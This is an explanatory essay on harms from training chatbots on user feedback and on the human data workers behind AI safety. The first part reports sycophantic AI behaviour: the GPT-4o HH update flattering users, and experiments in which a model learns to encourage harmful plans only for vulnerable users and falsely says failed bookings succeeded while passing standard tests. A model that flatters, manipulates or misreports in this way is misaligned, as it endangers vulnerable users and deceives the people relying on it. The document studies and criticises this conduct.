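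*Sycophancy* is the tendency of a chatbot to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. Sycophantic answers also made people trust the models more. That trust makes the problem worse when models learn from users' reactions, since people may return more often to a chatbot that flatters them and give it better ratings.

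*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by about 7.6 percentage points on plain questions, and by about 11 points when the user also stated a belief. The experiment did not use thumbs-up data, but if users reward warmth, training on their reactions can be expected to make models warmer.

Users are sometimes right about what is good for them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' posts about ChatGPT, found serious concern about sycophancy in about 9.5% of the discussions, including worries that constant validation had encouraged people to cut off relationships. Other users valued the support, and one who claimed to be a mental health professional defended the affirming style as a legitimate technique.

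Companies often judge new versions of a chatbot by how much people use them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in production, describes A/B tests that judge every model update mainly by how many people use the chatbot in a given period and how much they use it. Someone who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day because she has stopped seeing her friends would raise both measures.

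Weisenthal compares chatbot engineers to doctors who constantly run randomized trials and update the treatment with the results. He suggests that the engineers have more freedom to experiment than doctors because the stakes in chat are often lower, at least in theory. He makes an exception for major life advice, which a great many people were seeking from chatbots by 2025.

### Experiments with simulated users

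Williams and colleagues tested the effects of training a chatbot only on user feedback. They used a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had other language models play the users. In one setting, a user told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use or theft. In another, a user asked for help booking a flight, but the booking tool was broken and the user could not see the error. In the other two, users asked for advice on whether to try something harmful or asked questions about politics. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the good and bad ratings, then let it talk to more users.

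Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreed with extreme political views.

The simulated users in these first runs all rewarded harmful answers, which is unrealistic. The researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that they gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them from their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This happened even when the background did not describe the user as gullible.

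A made-up example shows why training finds this strategy. Suppose that 60% of ordinary users approve of honest advice and only 40% approve of encouragement to do something harmful. Among gameable users, 20% approve of honest advice and 90% approve of encouragement. With 2% gameable users, the overall approval rates are:

| The chatbot's behavior | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 59.2% |
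| Encourages everyone | 41.0% |
| Encourages only gameable users | 60.6% |

The policy that most harms the vulnerable group, the gameable users, also has the highest approval. A company that looked only at the average would see a gain of 1.4 percentage points and no sign of trouble among 98% of its users. As with bandit algorithms, the average hides a burden on one group. But gameable users bear this burden for as long as the system uses what it has learned, not just while it is learning.

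Standard tests didn't reveal the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Mixing in standard safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behavior. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them.

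The experiment is strong evidence that this kind of training can lead a model to single out a vulnerable minority. It doesn't show how many real users are vulnerable, because Williams and colleagues chose the 2% themselves and told the simulated users what to reward. Companies also combine user feedback with other rewards, as Meta did, which should weaken the effect. But the researchers found similar behavior in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, and expected better training methods to make manipulation more effective.

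Later work with real users has not settled whether the harm is concentrated in the same way. Meta divided its results by topic, not by users' vulnerability. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), a more recent live experiment, measured something closer to welfare. The experiment trained a chatbot on a mixture of longer-term outcomes so that keeping users was not rewarded on its own, tracked signs of distress, and would have stopped if distress or complaints had risen. The paper acknowledges that the same method could be used to maximize engagement alone.

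### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, and GPT-4o was the default model for most of them. OpenAI gave its own account of that month's update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for its investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

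The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The Times reported that staff had identified "the culprit" as giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The new signal is therefore a likely cause, but how much it contributed is uncertain because neither OpenAI nor the Times describes a test that removed it and kept the other changes.

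The engineers made many candidate versions, kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, and then A/B tested those on some users. The winner was known inside the company as HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Before release, HH also went through a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the Times that HH had "felt off". It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Managers gave the good A/B test results more weight than the staff's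 warning, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user jokingly asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, the chatbot said the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

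OpenAI described the restored version, GG, which dated from late March, as more balanced. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them, so the rollback returned users to a model that was less flattering but still flattering. According to the Times, OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding.

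People who got HH in the A/B test took part in an experiment, so any harm it did them was learning-time harm. The hundreds of millions who got it after April 24 are closer to users of a finished product, since OpenAI released HH because it seemed better and would presumably have done so without wanting more data. The result of the knowledge test depends on what OpenAI was trying to learn. Perfect knowledge of what helps people would have prevented the harm, but perfect knowledge of what gets a thumbs-up could have made the flattery worse.

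### Which crises the update could have caused

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital, and three died. The count covers ChatGPT in general, and some of the best-known cases can't be attributed to the April release.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the release of HH. He had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, which sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him practical instructions. Neither OpenAI nor the Times suggests that he was in the HH test. GG came out about two weeks before his death, so it could have played a part at the end, but his conversations with ChatGPT began in 2024. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in Connecticut. Fortune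 (2025) reported that her heirs allege ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions. HH had been out of use for more than three months when they died.

Also in March, Altman received the first emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The new thumbs signal in HH can't explain these emails. Sycophancy in earlier versions may have come from ordinary RLHF, since paid annotators also tend to prefer agreement, or from other parts of the training. Blaming the sycophancy on one bad update would make it seem briefer and easier to fix than it was.

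It is also hard to show that any version caused a particular crisis. Some people who don't use chatbots have delusions or suicidal thoughts, and ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so some would have a crisis while using it even if it had no effect. The Times's cases show what the chatbot told people in crisis, but there is no comparison group. They also include only the people reporters found, so they can't be used to estimate how common such crises are.

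Larger studies do not establish how much harm ChatGPT caused. In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more. After releasing a new model, GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This estimate indicates how many people were at risk, not how many became ill because of ChatGPT. Altman had referred to a "very small percentage" of users in fragile states, but mental health professionals told the Times that 5% to 15% of the population might be prone to delusional thinking.

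A randomized comparison would be much better evidence, and OpenAI ran one when it tested HH. But the test measured ratings, preferences and usage, and OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress. Even if it had been, a small test might have missed a rare harm, and a larger one would have exposed many more people to it. Suppose a new version raised the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.09%. With 100,000 users on each version, that would mean about 70 people against 90, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. With a million users on each, it would mean about 700 against 900, which is very unlikely to be chance.

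There is better evidence that developers can change how a chatbot responds to people in crisis. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns over long conversations. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

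### Where the lawsuits stand

In February 2026, a California court order brought together twelve cases against OpenAI in San Francisco as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The motion behind the order discussed eight of them, as summarized in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Five of those eight were over the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. In April 2026, a judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate federal lawsuit over the deaths in Connecticut, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

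Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on October 14, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims and cite sycophancy as evidence that it manipulated users to increase engagement. Private plaintiffs filed five more suits that week. As of mid-October, no court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI is liable for any of the deaths.

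OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death. It argues that he had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT, that he got around the chatbot's safeguards by claiming to be writing a character, and that ChatGPT directed him to sources of help more than 100 times.

Most of the coordinated claims concern the design of GPT-4o as a whole, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove that the thumbs signal caused any harm. But one suit comes close to alleging learning-time harm. The family of Amaurie Lacey, who died at 17, accuses OpenAI of a strategy of releasing powerful products and "learning from what happens", according to Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group involved in many of the cases. If the court accepts this allegation, it would suggest that OpenAI released the model partly to gather information.

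### Can only real use reveal these faults?

Companies have a serious argument for learning from live users. Jackson and colleagues point out that simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer. A model can raise its score on an artificial test by cheating, but real users who need working code will complain, which makes each attempt to cheat something like a bug report. OpenAI argues that it can't predict every problem through testing and that real use helps it notice subtle changes in tone or style.

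The HH episode partly supports them. The automated test results looked good, but public complaints exposed the problem within days. Williams and colleagues also found that standard tests could miss harmful behavior entirely. An estimate like OpenAI's 0.07% has to come from real conversations, because nobody can determine in a laboratory how many users will arrive in distress.

But OpenAI could have discovered that HH was sycophantic without releasing it to half a billion people. Its staff had noticed before release that something was wrong. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. In this case live use hid the fault, because the users in the A/B test liked HH and OpenAI put their approval above its staff's doubts. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over such doubts even when the A/B results are good.

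Real users are also much better at exposing faults that annoy them than faults they enjoy. A programmer notices a broken tool call, but someone who is becoming convinced that he has discovered a world-changing formula may give the chatbot a thumbs-up every day. The public outcry over HH came from people who found the flattery ridiculous, who were probably not the people most endangered by it. GG, which was less absurd, went back into service.

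Composer's faults also support the argument less than they first appear to. Real use revealed them, but training on real use had also produced them, by rewarding the model in a way it could exploit. Careful engineers might have foreseen that throwing out broken tool calls would let the model make them without penalty. Still, it is hard to foresee every such loophole, and finding this one did little harm. That seems a reasonable trade for a coding assistant whose work users can check.

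For a chatbot that people confide in, the companies' argument supports monitoring real use much better than it supports rewarding the model for users' approval. A company can check a sample of conversations for signs of distress without training the model to earn a thumbs-up. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for models optimized for well-being, describes users who told a chatbot that they were frightened by what they were experiencing, while it kept affirming their interpretation of events. A system that recorded only ratings would have missed the warning in their messages.

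## Annotators who read and rate harmful output

Users' reactions are a poor guide to when a chatbot should refuse, because a man who asks how to poison his wife won't give a refusal a good rating. Developers have therefore hired people, usually through contractors, to read and judge such requests and answers. Contractors can rarely warn these workers fully about what they will see, because the workers' job is to find out what a text or video contains.

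### Why the training needs readers

Developers usually filter harmful text with a classifier rather than a list of forbidden words, since "I'll kill him" can be a real threat or just an expression of annoyance. Annotators label thousands of examples by hand, and training adjusts the classifier until its labels mostly match theirs. *Tasked with Troubling Content* (The National Law Review, 2025) describes people doing this "over and over and over" until the model can separate harmful content from safe content. The developer can then use the classifier to clean a chatbot's training data, catch dangerous requests or block bad answers.

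Teaching a chatbot to refuse takes similar judgments. An annotator might read a request for help with following an ex-girlfriend, then compare an answer that offers a few tips with one that declines. If annotators are careless, the chatbot may also learn to refuse a woman who wants to know whether there is a tracker on her car. Annotators have to read both requests closely to tell them apart.

Labeling more obvious examples, such as blunt threats, does little to improve a classifier that already recognizes them, so developers have reason to send annotators the borderline cases. Several people may need to read the same passage, because any one of them can make a mistake. Suppose a developer wants three labels on each of 10,000 violent passages. If a worker labels 200 in a shift, the project takes 150 shifts. Models can now do some of this labeling, but a person still has to check a sample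 of it.

Some annotators view disturbing material for work unrelated to safety. *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, Rojas's report for the news agency AFP, describes workers who annotated thousands of crime scene images so that a model could learn to write autopsy reports. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeler, said workers had to zoom in on dead people's wounds to outline them.

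### Sama's work for OpenAI

The best-known case predates ChatGPT's release. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in Time that OpenAI had hired Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company with offices in Nairobi, to label passages describing child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture. OpenAI used the labels to build a tool for detecting such text, and the tool later became part of ChatGPT.

OpenAI's contracts paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, and the workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Sama said the $12.50 also had to cover buildings, benefits and managers. Workers told Time that they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama said the number was 70. Sama offered counseling, but some workers said it didn't help and that the pressure to be productive left little time for it.

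Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, after a separate pilot project in which it had collected sexual and violent images for OpenAI. Some of the images were illegal in the United States, and OpenAI said it had never intended to ask for illegal images. The labelers were no longer exposed to the harmful material, but most moved to lower-paid work without their monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and others lost their jobs.

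### Three jobs that are easy to confuse

Sama's workers labeled existing text by category. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Michael Geoffrey Asia did the same with video, spending eight hours a day at a laptop in Kenya annotating what happened in every frame of pornographic films.

Workers who *rate a model's answers* judge new output, and they often have to prompt the model to get it. Workers who are suing the data company Scale AI say they had to discuss topics such as "How to poison a person?" with a chatbot. Some say these conversations went on for hours, with the chatbot asking one follow-up question after another. When the worker's aim is to make the model misbehave, the job is called red-teaming.

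*Moderating a platform* means deciding whether a user's post stays up. Reece Young and Ashley Velez reviewed videos that TikTok users had reported, including scenes of bestiality and violence against children. TikTok needed those decisions whether or not it used them to train AI models.

Journalists and campaigners often describe all three groups as the workers behind AI, partly because the same outsourcing companies employ them. Sama, for example, moderated Facebook posts for Meta and labeled text for OpenAI. Some jobs fit none of the three descriptions. After his labeling shift, Asia worked as the hidden human behind AI "sex bots", exchanging sexual messages with lonely strangers. This work served customers, so any harm from it was learning-time harm only if the company also trained a model on his messages.

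Evidence about moderators doesn't automatically apply to raters, because there is no good reason to assume that the two jobs are equally harmful. Most of the court rulings so far concern moderators, who often watch real people suffer. A rater may read only about invented events but has to take part in the conversation.

### From the client to the worker

Suppose an AI company wants its chatbot to recognize threats against a partner. Its staff collect several thousand messages, write a guide to the categories and hire a contractor. One of the largest contractors is Scale AI, whose clients include OpenAI, Microsoft and the US Defense Department. Scale AI recruits freelancers through its subsidiaries Outlier and Remotasks and hires some people through a staffing firm, HireArt. Two or three companies may separate the person who wants the labels from the person who supplies them.

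A worker may learn what the job involves only after starting it. For *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work*, Cockerell (2025) interviewed James Oyange, who thought he had taken a customer service job at a call center in Nairobi but found himself moderating social media. A researcher quoted by BehanBox says online advertisements for data work in India often leave out the nature of the job, the hours and the end customer. Many contractors also require a non-disclosure agreement, which makes it harder for new recruits to learn about the work from people who have done it.

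The contractor's software then puts the messages in a queue, and most of the exposure happens as the worker reads and labels them. The contractor could sort the queue beforehand to keep descriptions of rape from somebody who agreed only to read insults. But if software could sort the messages perfectly, the client would hardly need a person to label them, so the software is most likely to missort the messages that most need a human label.

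One student who worked for Outlier had expected "no gore, like no blood" and no nudity, but received a pornographic audio recording to transcribe, according to The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*. TikTok sorted videos into queues, some of which were supposed to exclude graphic content, but Young and Velez allege that the sorting was so inaccurate that they got no relief.

Some companies say workers can avoid disturbing material. Scale AI told AFP that it always warns workers about sensitive topics and that they can stop a task at any time. A source at the company told The Guardian that it shuts down tasks when somebody flags inappropriate content, and that it doesn't accept projects involving pornography or child sexual abuse material. Young and Velez say TikTok claimed that moderators could opt out of viewing child pornography altogether.

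Skipping has limits even when the company honors it. By the time a worker knows a passage is bad enough to skip, she has read at least part of it. If the contractor still needs a label, the passage goes to someone else. A freelancer paid by the task may also earn nothing for an unfinished one, and an employee may fall behind a quota. According to Young and Velez, some TikTok moderators had to watch thousands of videos a day with an accuracy of up to 95%, while the software flagged breaks of even a couple of minutes.

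After a worker labels a message, a reviewer may also read it to check the label. The contractor then sends the labels to the client, which uses them for training. The people who wrote the labeling guide may have seen only a few of the messages.

### Who does the work and what it pays

The sociologist Antonio Casilli interviewed workers from 30 countries and found that most data labelers live in low-wage countries, are between 18 and 30, and earn little for their level of education. The advocacy group Equidem based its 2025 report on 113 labelers and moderators in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025).

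In India, companies have moved some of the work to small towns and rural areas, where labor is cheaper and many of the recruits are women, according to The Week's *The Indian women trawling the worst of the internet to train AI*. Anuj Behal reported on one of them, Monsumi Murmu, in The Guardian in February 2026. She works on the veranda of her family's home, one of the few places with a steady mobile signal. On an average day she judges up to 800 videos and images to train algorithms to recognize violence and abuse, according to the excerpt in Briefly's *In the end, you feel blank*. In an eight-hour day, that would be one every 36 seconds. "In the end, you don't feel disturbed – you feel blank," she said, as quoted in The Siasat Daily's *The Indian women who watch Internet's worst content so AI can moderate*.

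About 70,000 people in India check social media content, including child sexual abuse, for around 20,000 rupees (roughly $200) a month, according to the Hindi newspaper Dainik Bhaskar (2026). Privacy International's *Content moderators struggle with working conditions* reports that moderators in Hyderabad earned less than £8 a day in 2023.

The United States also has a large data workforce. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the tech workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on 15 interviews and a survey of 160 US data workers. Some of the better-paid raters work for GlobalLogic, a Google contractor. Casilli (2025) quotes their wages in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*.

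| Work | Reported pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling text for OpenAI at Sama, Kenya, 2021–22 | $1.32 to $2 an hour, take-home | Time |
| Moderating in Hyderabad, India, 2023 | Under £8 a day | Privacy International |
| Checking social media content in India, 2026 | About 20,000 rupees a month | Dainik Bhaskar |
| Labeling from home in Medellín, Colombia, 2025 | 5 to 25 US cents a task | Rojas |
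| US data work, 2025 | Median of $15 an hour | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Rating Google's AI at GlobalLogic, US, 2025 | From $16 an hour, or $21 for "super raters" | Casilli |
| Expert work on Outlier, 2025 | $30 to $50 an hour | Rojas |

These figures don't account for the cost of living, which is much lower in Hyderabad than in Boston. They also leave out unpaid time. The US workers had a median of 29 paid hours a week, which at $15 an hour comes to $22,620 a year. But 26% of them spent more than eight hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% got paid when no tasks were available. A worker with 29 paid hours and eight unpaid hours would average less than $12 an hour. A union collected these answers from a small group, so the percentages may not hold for US data workers in general.

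Some workers also say they were paid less than promised, or not at all. Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, alleges that Scale AI promised $25 to $40 an hour but used an algorithm to reduce or refuse payment when a project ran past its time limit, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who labels data in Medellín for five platforms, told AFP that a former employer never paid her about $900 for three months' work. A non-disclosure agreement prevented her from naming the employer.

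Scale AI says it pays at least the minimum wage everywhere it operates. That is hard to reconcile with Rojas's report that Remotasks pays about one US cent for tasks that can take hours.

Workers in Kenya have begun to organize through the Data Labelers Association, a Nairobi group that had 800 members in October 2025. Kanyugi is its vice-president, and Asia became its secretary general after he stopped working for AI companies. In 2026 it was campaigning for better pay, benefits and mental health care, and an end to strict non-disclosure agreements. Its proposed code of conduct would give labelers an employment contract, breaks, and psychological support if they see harmful content. Kenya has no law on data annotation, so for now the association has to persuade companies to accept these terms.

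### What companies and workers say about support

Scale AI says it offers mental health resources and an anonymous support hotline. Anthropic told AFP that its subcontractors must follow rules on well-being for people who handle sensitive content and must pay data labelers at least $16 an hour. OpenAI said it has strict rules on safety and fair pay and acts against subcontractors that break them. Google said it imposes a code of conduct and carries out regular audits.

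Workers often describe getting little or no mental health support. Kanyugi said that people who spent whole days looking at corpses got none. The Hyderabad moderators had wellness coaches, but said the coaches did little except move them to a less sensitive queue until they felt better. The Guardian contacted eight annotation and moderation companies in India, and only two said they provided psychological support, according to an excerpt Stephens (2026) posted in *'In the end, you feel blank'*.

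Both sides may be telling the truth, because the companies are describing their policies while the workers are describing particular projects, sometimes two contractors away from the company that wrote the policy. Neither side is neutral, since companies want to avoid liability and people hurt by the work are presumably more likely than others to talk to a reporter or a lawyer. But non-disclosure agreements and fear of dismissal probably keep some injured workers quiet. GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 people working on Google's Gemini in September 2025, after several had complained about pay and conditions.

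Contractors could settle part of the dispute by publishing how often workers skip harmful tasks and whether those who skip get less work afterward. If workers are not penalized for skipping, those who skip should earn about as much as those who don't.

### Schuster v. Scale AI

*Schuster v. Scale AI* is the clearest legal test for people who rate AI output. On January 17, 2025, a group of contract workers sued Scale AI, Outlier AI and a related company, Smart Ecosystem, in federal court in California (Morgante 2025, *AI Trainers Exposed to 'Deeply Unsettling' Content File Suit*). They allege that the companies failed to tell them how disturbing the work would be, ignored their requests for support and retaliated against people who complained.

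The plaintiffs say that they had to enter and monitor material about suicide, child sexual assault and violence, and that they developed depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) as a result. They also claim moral injury and "institutional betrayal", the added harm done when an employer fails to prevent distress or respond to it properly. They are suing for negligence and unfair competition.

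A Scale AI spokesperson, Joe Osborne, replied that the company follows the law and has safeguards, including wellness programs and the ability to opt out, according to Best of AI's summary of a TechCrunch article. He also criticized the plaintiffs' law firm for earlier unsuccessful suits against tech companies. No ruling on whether Scale AI is responsible for the injuries appears to have been published by early December 2026.

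The case closely fits the definition of learning-time harm. The plaintiffs say they had the conversations to train models, and they were not moderating posts for a platform. The companies' promise of a right to opt out will probably matter a lot, because the companies would be much harder to blame for exposure that workers knew about and could easily refuse.

### The Kenyan suits against Meta

The Kenyan suits concern Facebook moderators. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta and Sama in 2022, and more than 180 others sued in 2023 after losing their jobs. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it is a foreign company and didn't employ the moderators. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in both cases. This allowed the claims to proceed but didn't decide whether they were justified.

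Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that 30 former moderators have filed a newer claim seeking 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, roughly $28 million, from Meta and Sama's Kenyan company. Divided equally, that would be more than $900,000 each. One of the workers, identified in court papers as MAE, accuses the companies of abuse, intimidation and dismissing people who did not comply. These are allegations, and the amount sought is not an estimate of what a court would award.

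The moderators' campaign continued in November 2026, when the Oversight Lab, an African human rights organization, called for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter outsourcing rules, according to Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*. It was still unsettled whether Meta could avoid responsibility for workers it had never formally employed.

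### Moderators whose decisions may have trained AI

The strongest recent allegation that platforms used moderators to train AI comes from Barcelona. El Salto's *Moderadores de Facebook y TikTok* (2026) reports that Facebook and TikTok moderators working in one of the city's landmark towers believed they were tracking false news, but spent years looking at the worst content on social media. Its headline describes their mental health as "sacrificed" to train AI. A few days earlier, the Swiss site infosperber made the same accusation in *Facebook und Tiktok* (2026) and said that nobody had told the moderators what the viewing was for.

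If that is right, at least some of their distress was learning-time harm. The amount depends on how many of the posts needed a human decision anyway and how many the platforms sent only to get labels. Neither report gives this breakdown, and only the platforms are likely to have it.

The secrecy matters in either case because moderators who don't know the purpose of their work can't consider it when deciding whether to do the work. A moderator might accept a terrible day's work to protect children but refuse to do it for a company's software.

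Meta and TikTok have cut moderation teams in Ireland and Spain while relying more on AI and moving some of the work elsewhere (Israel, 2026, *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*). Workers whose decisions trained the new systems may have helped eliminate their own jobs. In the union's survey of US data workers, 36% believed they were training AI to replace them.

In Barcelona, the contractor Telus laid off 2,062 people in 2025 after Meta ended its contract. A minority union, FIST, asked a court in September 2026 to cancel the layoffs. FIST alleges that they were retaliation, since more than half of the workers had taken legal action over pay and some had sued over the psychological effects of the work. Telus and Meta say the reasons were economic, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). The court gave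 no date for its decision.

### Who pays for an injury

Meta's lawyer told the Barcelona court that Meta's relationship with Telus's local company was "purely commercial". Google similarly said of the dismissals at GlobalLogic that GlobalLogic, as the employer, was responsible for employment conditions. Such answers are often legally correct. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025), which spoke to about 100 moderators and other safety workers in 12 countries, argues that outsourcing enables exploitation and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable.

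In California, an employee injured at work can usually claim workers' compensation without proving that anybody was at fault. In return, the employee generally can't sue the employer for negligence. If the employer is a contractor, the worker ordinarily can't sue its client either, because the client has delegated responsibility for safety along with the work. The US District Court for the Northern District of California explains this in its *Order re Motion to Dismiss* (2023), in the case brought by Young and Velez.

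A client can lose this protection if it keeps control over how the contractor's staff do the work and contributes to an injury by using that control. It may also be liable for supplying unsafe equipment. Young worked for a staffing agency in Tennessee and Velez for Telus in Nevada, but they sued TikTok. They alleged that their employers did "little more than issue paychecks", while TikTok provided the training, ran the software and set the quotas.

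In May 2023 the judge allowed their negligence claim to proceed. He had to treat their allegations as true at that stage, so he didn't find that TikTok had injured them, but his reasoning could help annotators. The contractors could offer therapy, but they presumably couldn't alter TikTok's software to blur a video or sort the queues better. He didn't think a client should escape liability for blocking an obvious precaution just because a contractor could treat the damage afterward. He also rejected TikTok's argument that only physical injuries count.

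Under the ruling, a client that designs the software and closely supervises the work takes on a legal duty to do so carefully, so a client that hands over videos and asks no questions may be safer in court, even if its contractor's workers are worse off. The judge also noted that a client that promises a safety measure and negligently fails to provide it is liable for the resulting injuries, which gives moderators a claim if a promised opt-out isn't available in practice.

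A worker with a good claim may still not get a public trial. In a class action over TikTok videos, the same judge ordered a former contract moderator into private arbitration with the company she had worked for, according to Courthouse News' *TikTok wins bid to force arbitration in class action over workplace harms*.

Workers' compensation normally covers only employees, so freelancers have to prove that a company was negligent and that the work caused their illness, as the plaintiffs in *Schuster* are trying to do. Much therefore depends on whether they are legally freelancers. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside the company's usual business, and has an independent business doing that kind of work.

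McKinney argued that Scale AI's workers failed this test because labeling data is the company's main business and it monitored them with software that took periodic screenshots. Scale AI denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million, and a court has given the settlement preliminary approval, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. The fund covers people who worked for Scale AI while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. The settlement resolves claims over wages and hours, not trauma, and does not decide whether the workers were employees.

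In Europe, the privacy group Noyb has also complained about Outlier's surveillance of its 900,000 workers, according to Euronews' *Why should Big Tech see your tasks?* (2026). However, records of such close tracking could help injured workers show that a company controlled their work.

Spain has gone further than California in deciding that such injuries come from the job. One Barcelona moderator won a case that held the contractor Telus responsible for his mental illness, as Hadden (2024) reported in *Traumatized Facebook moderators blame bosses*. Another 344 moderators are now seeking up to €100,000 each from Meta as well as its contractors, according to Catalan News (2025). Labor inspectors had earlier fined Telus €40,985 over the work's effects on staff mental health, a columnist noted in Ara. About 2,100 people worked there, so the fine was roughly €20 per worker.

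## Red-teamers who provoke harmful output on purpose

Red-teamers play malicious people to get a model to produce harmful text, record and rate the output, and then start again, whereas annotators mostly judge harmful text that already exists. Pendse and colleagues call the red-teamers' work "interactional labor" and argue that it can injure people in ways that reading alone does not.

### The argument from participation

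Their argument runs as follows:

1. Taking part in something harmful affects people differently from seeing it.
2. People feel stress when they hurt a virtual victim, even if they know that nobody is suffering.
3. Red-teamers take part in creating harmful material.
4. Red-teaming therefore carries its own risk of moral injury, on top of the risk from exposure.

Most of the evidence that participating in harm affects mental health comes from soldiers and slaughterhouse workers. Pendse and colleagues cite several studies in which US veterans who had killed someone in war had more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after the researchers accounted for exposure to violence. Researchers have also linked killing animals to slaughterhouse workers' symptoms of PTSD, intrusive thoughts, and higher rates of depression and anxiety.

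These studies make it plausible that what people do can hurt them, as well as what they see, but they are a poor guide to how much red-teamers' own actions hurt them. A soldier who kills has ended a life, often while fearing for his own. A slaughterhouse worker who kills animals also watches them die all day, so we can't tell from her symptoms whether the killing or the watching caused them. A red-teamer who gets a chatbot to write a racist joke has hurt nobody and has probably made the chatbot less likely to write one for somebody else.

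A red-teamer may feel ashamed even if she never doubts that the work is worth doing. Pendse and colleagues draw on the psychologist E. Tory Higgins, who proposed that people suffer when the way they see themselves doesn't match the way they think they ought to be. A tester who finds it easy to write like a racist, for example, may question her own character. However, moral injury can come from witnessing a wrong as well as from committing one, so a moderator who only watches videos can suffer it too. Finding moral injury among red-teamers would therefore not prove that writing in a harmful role had caused it.

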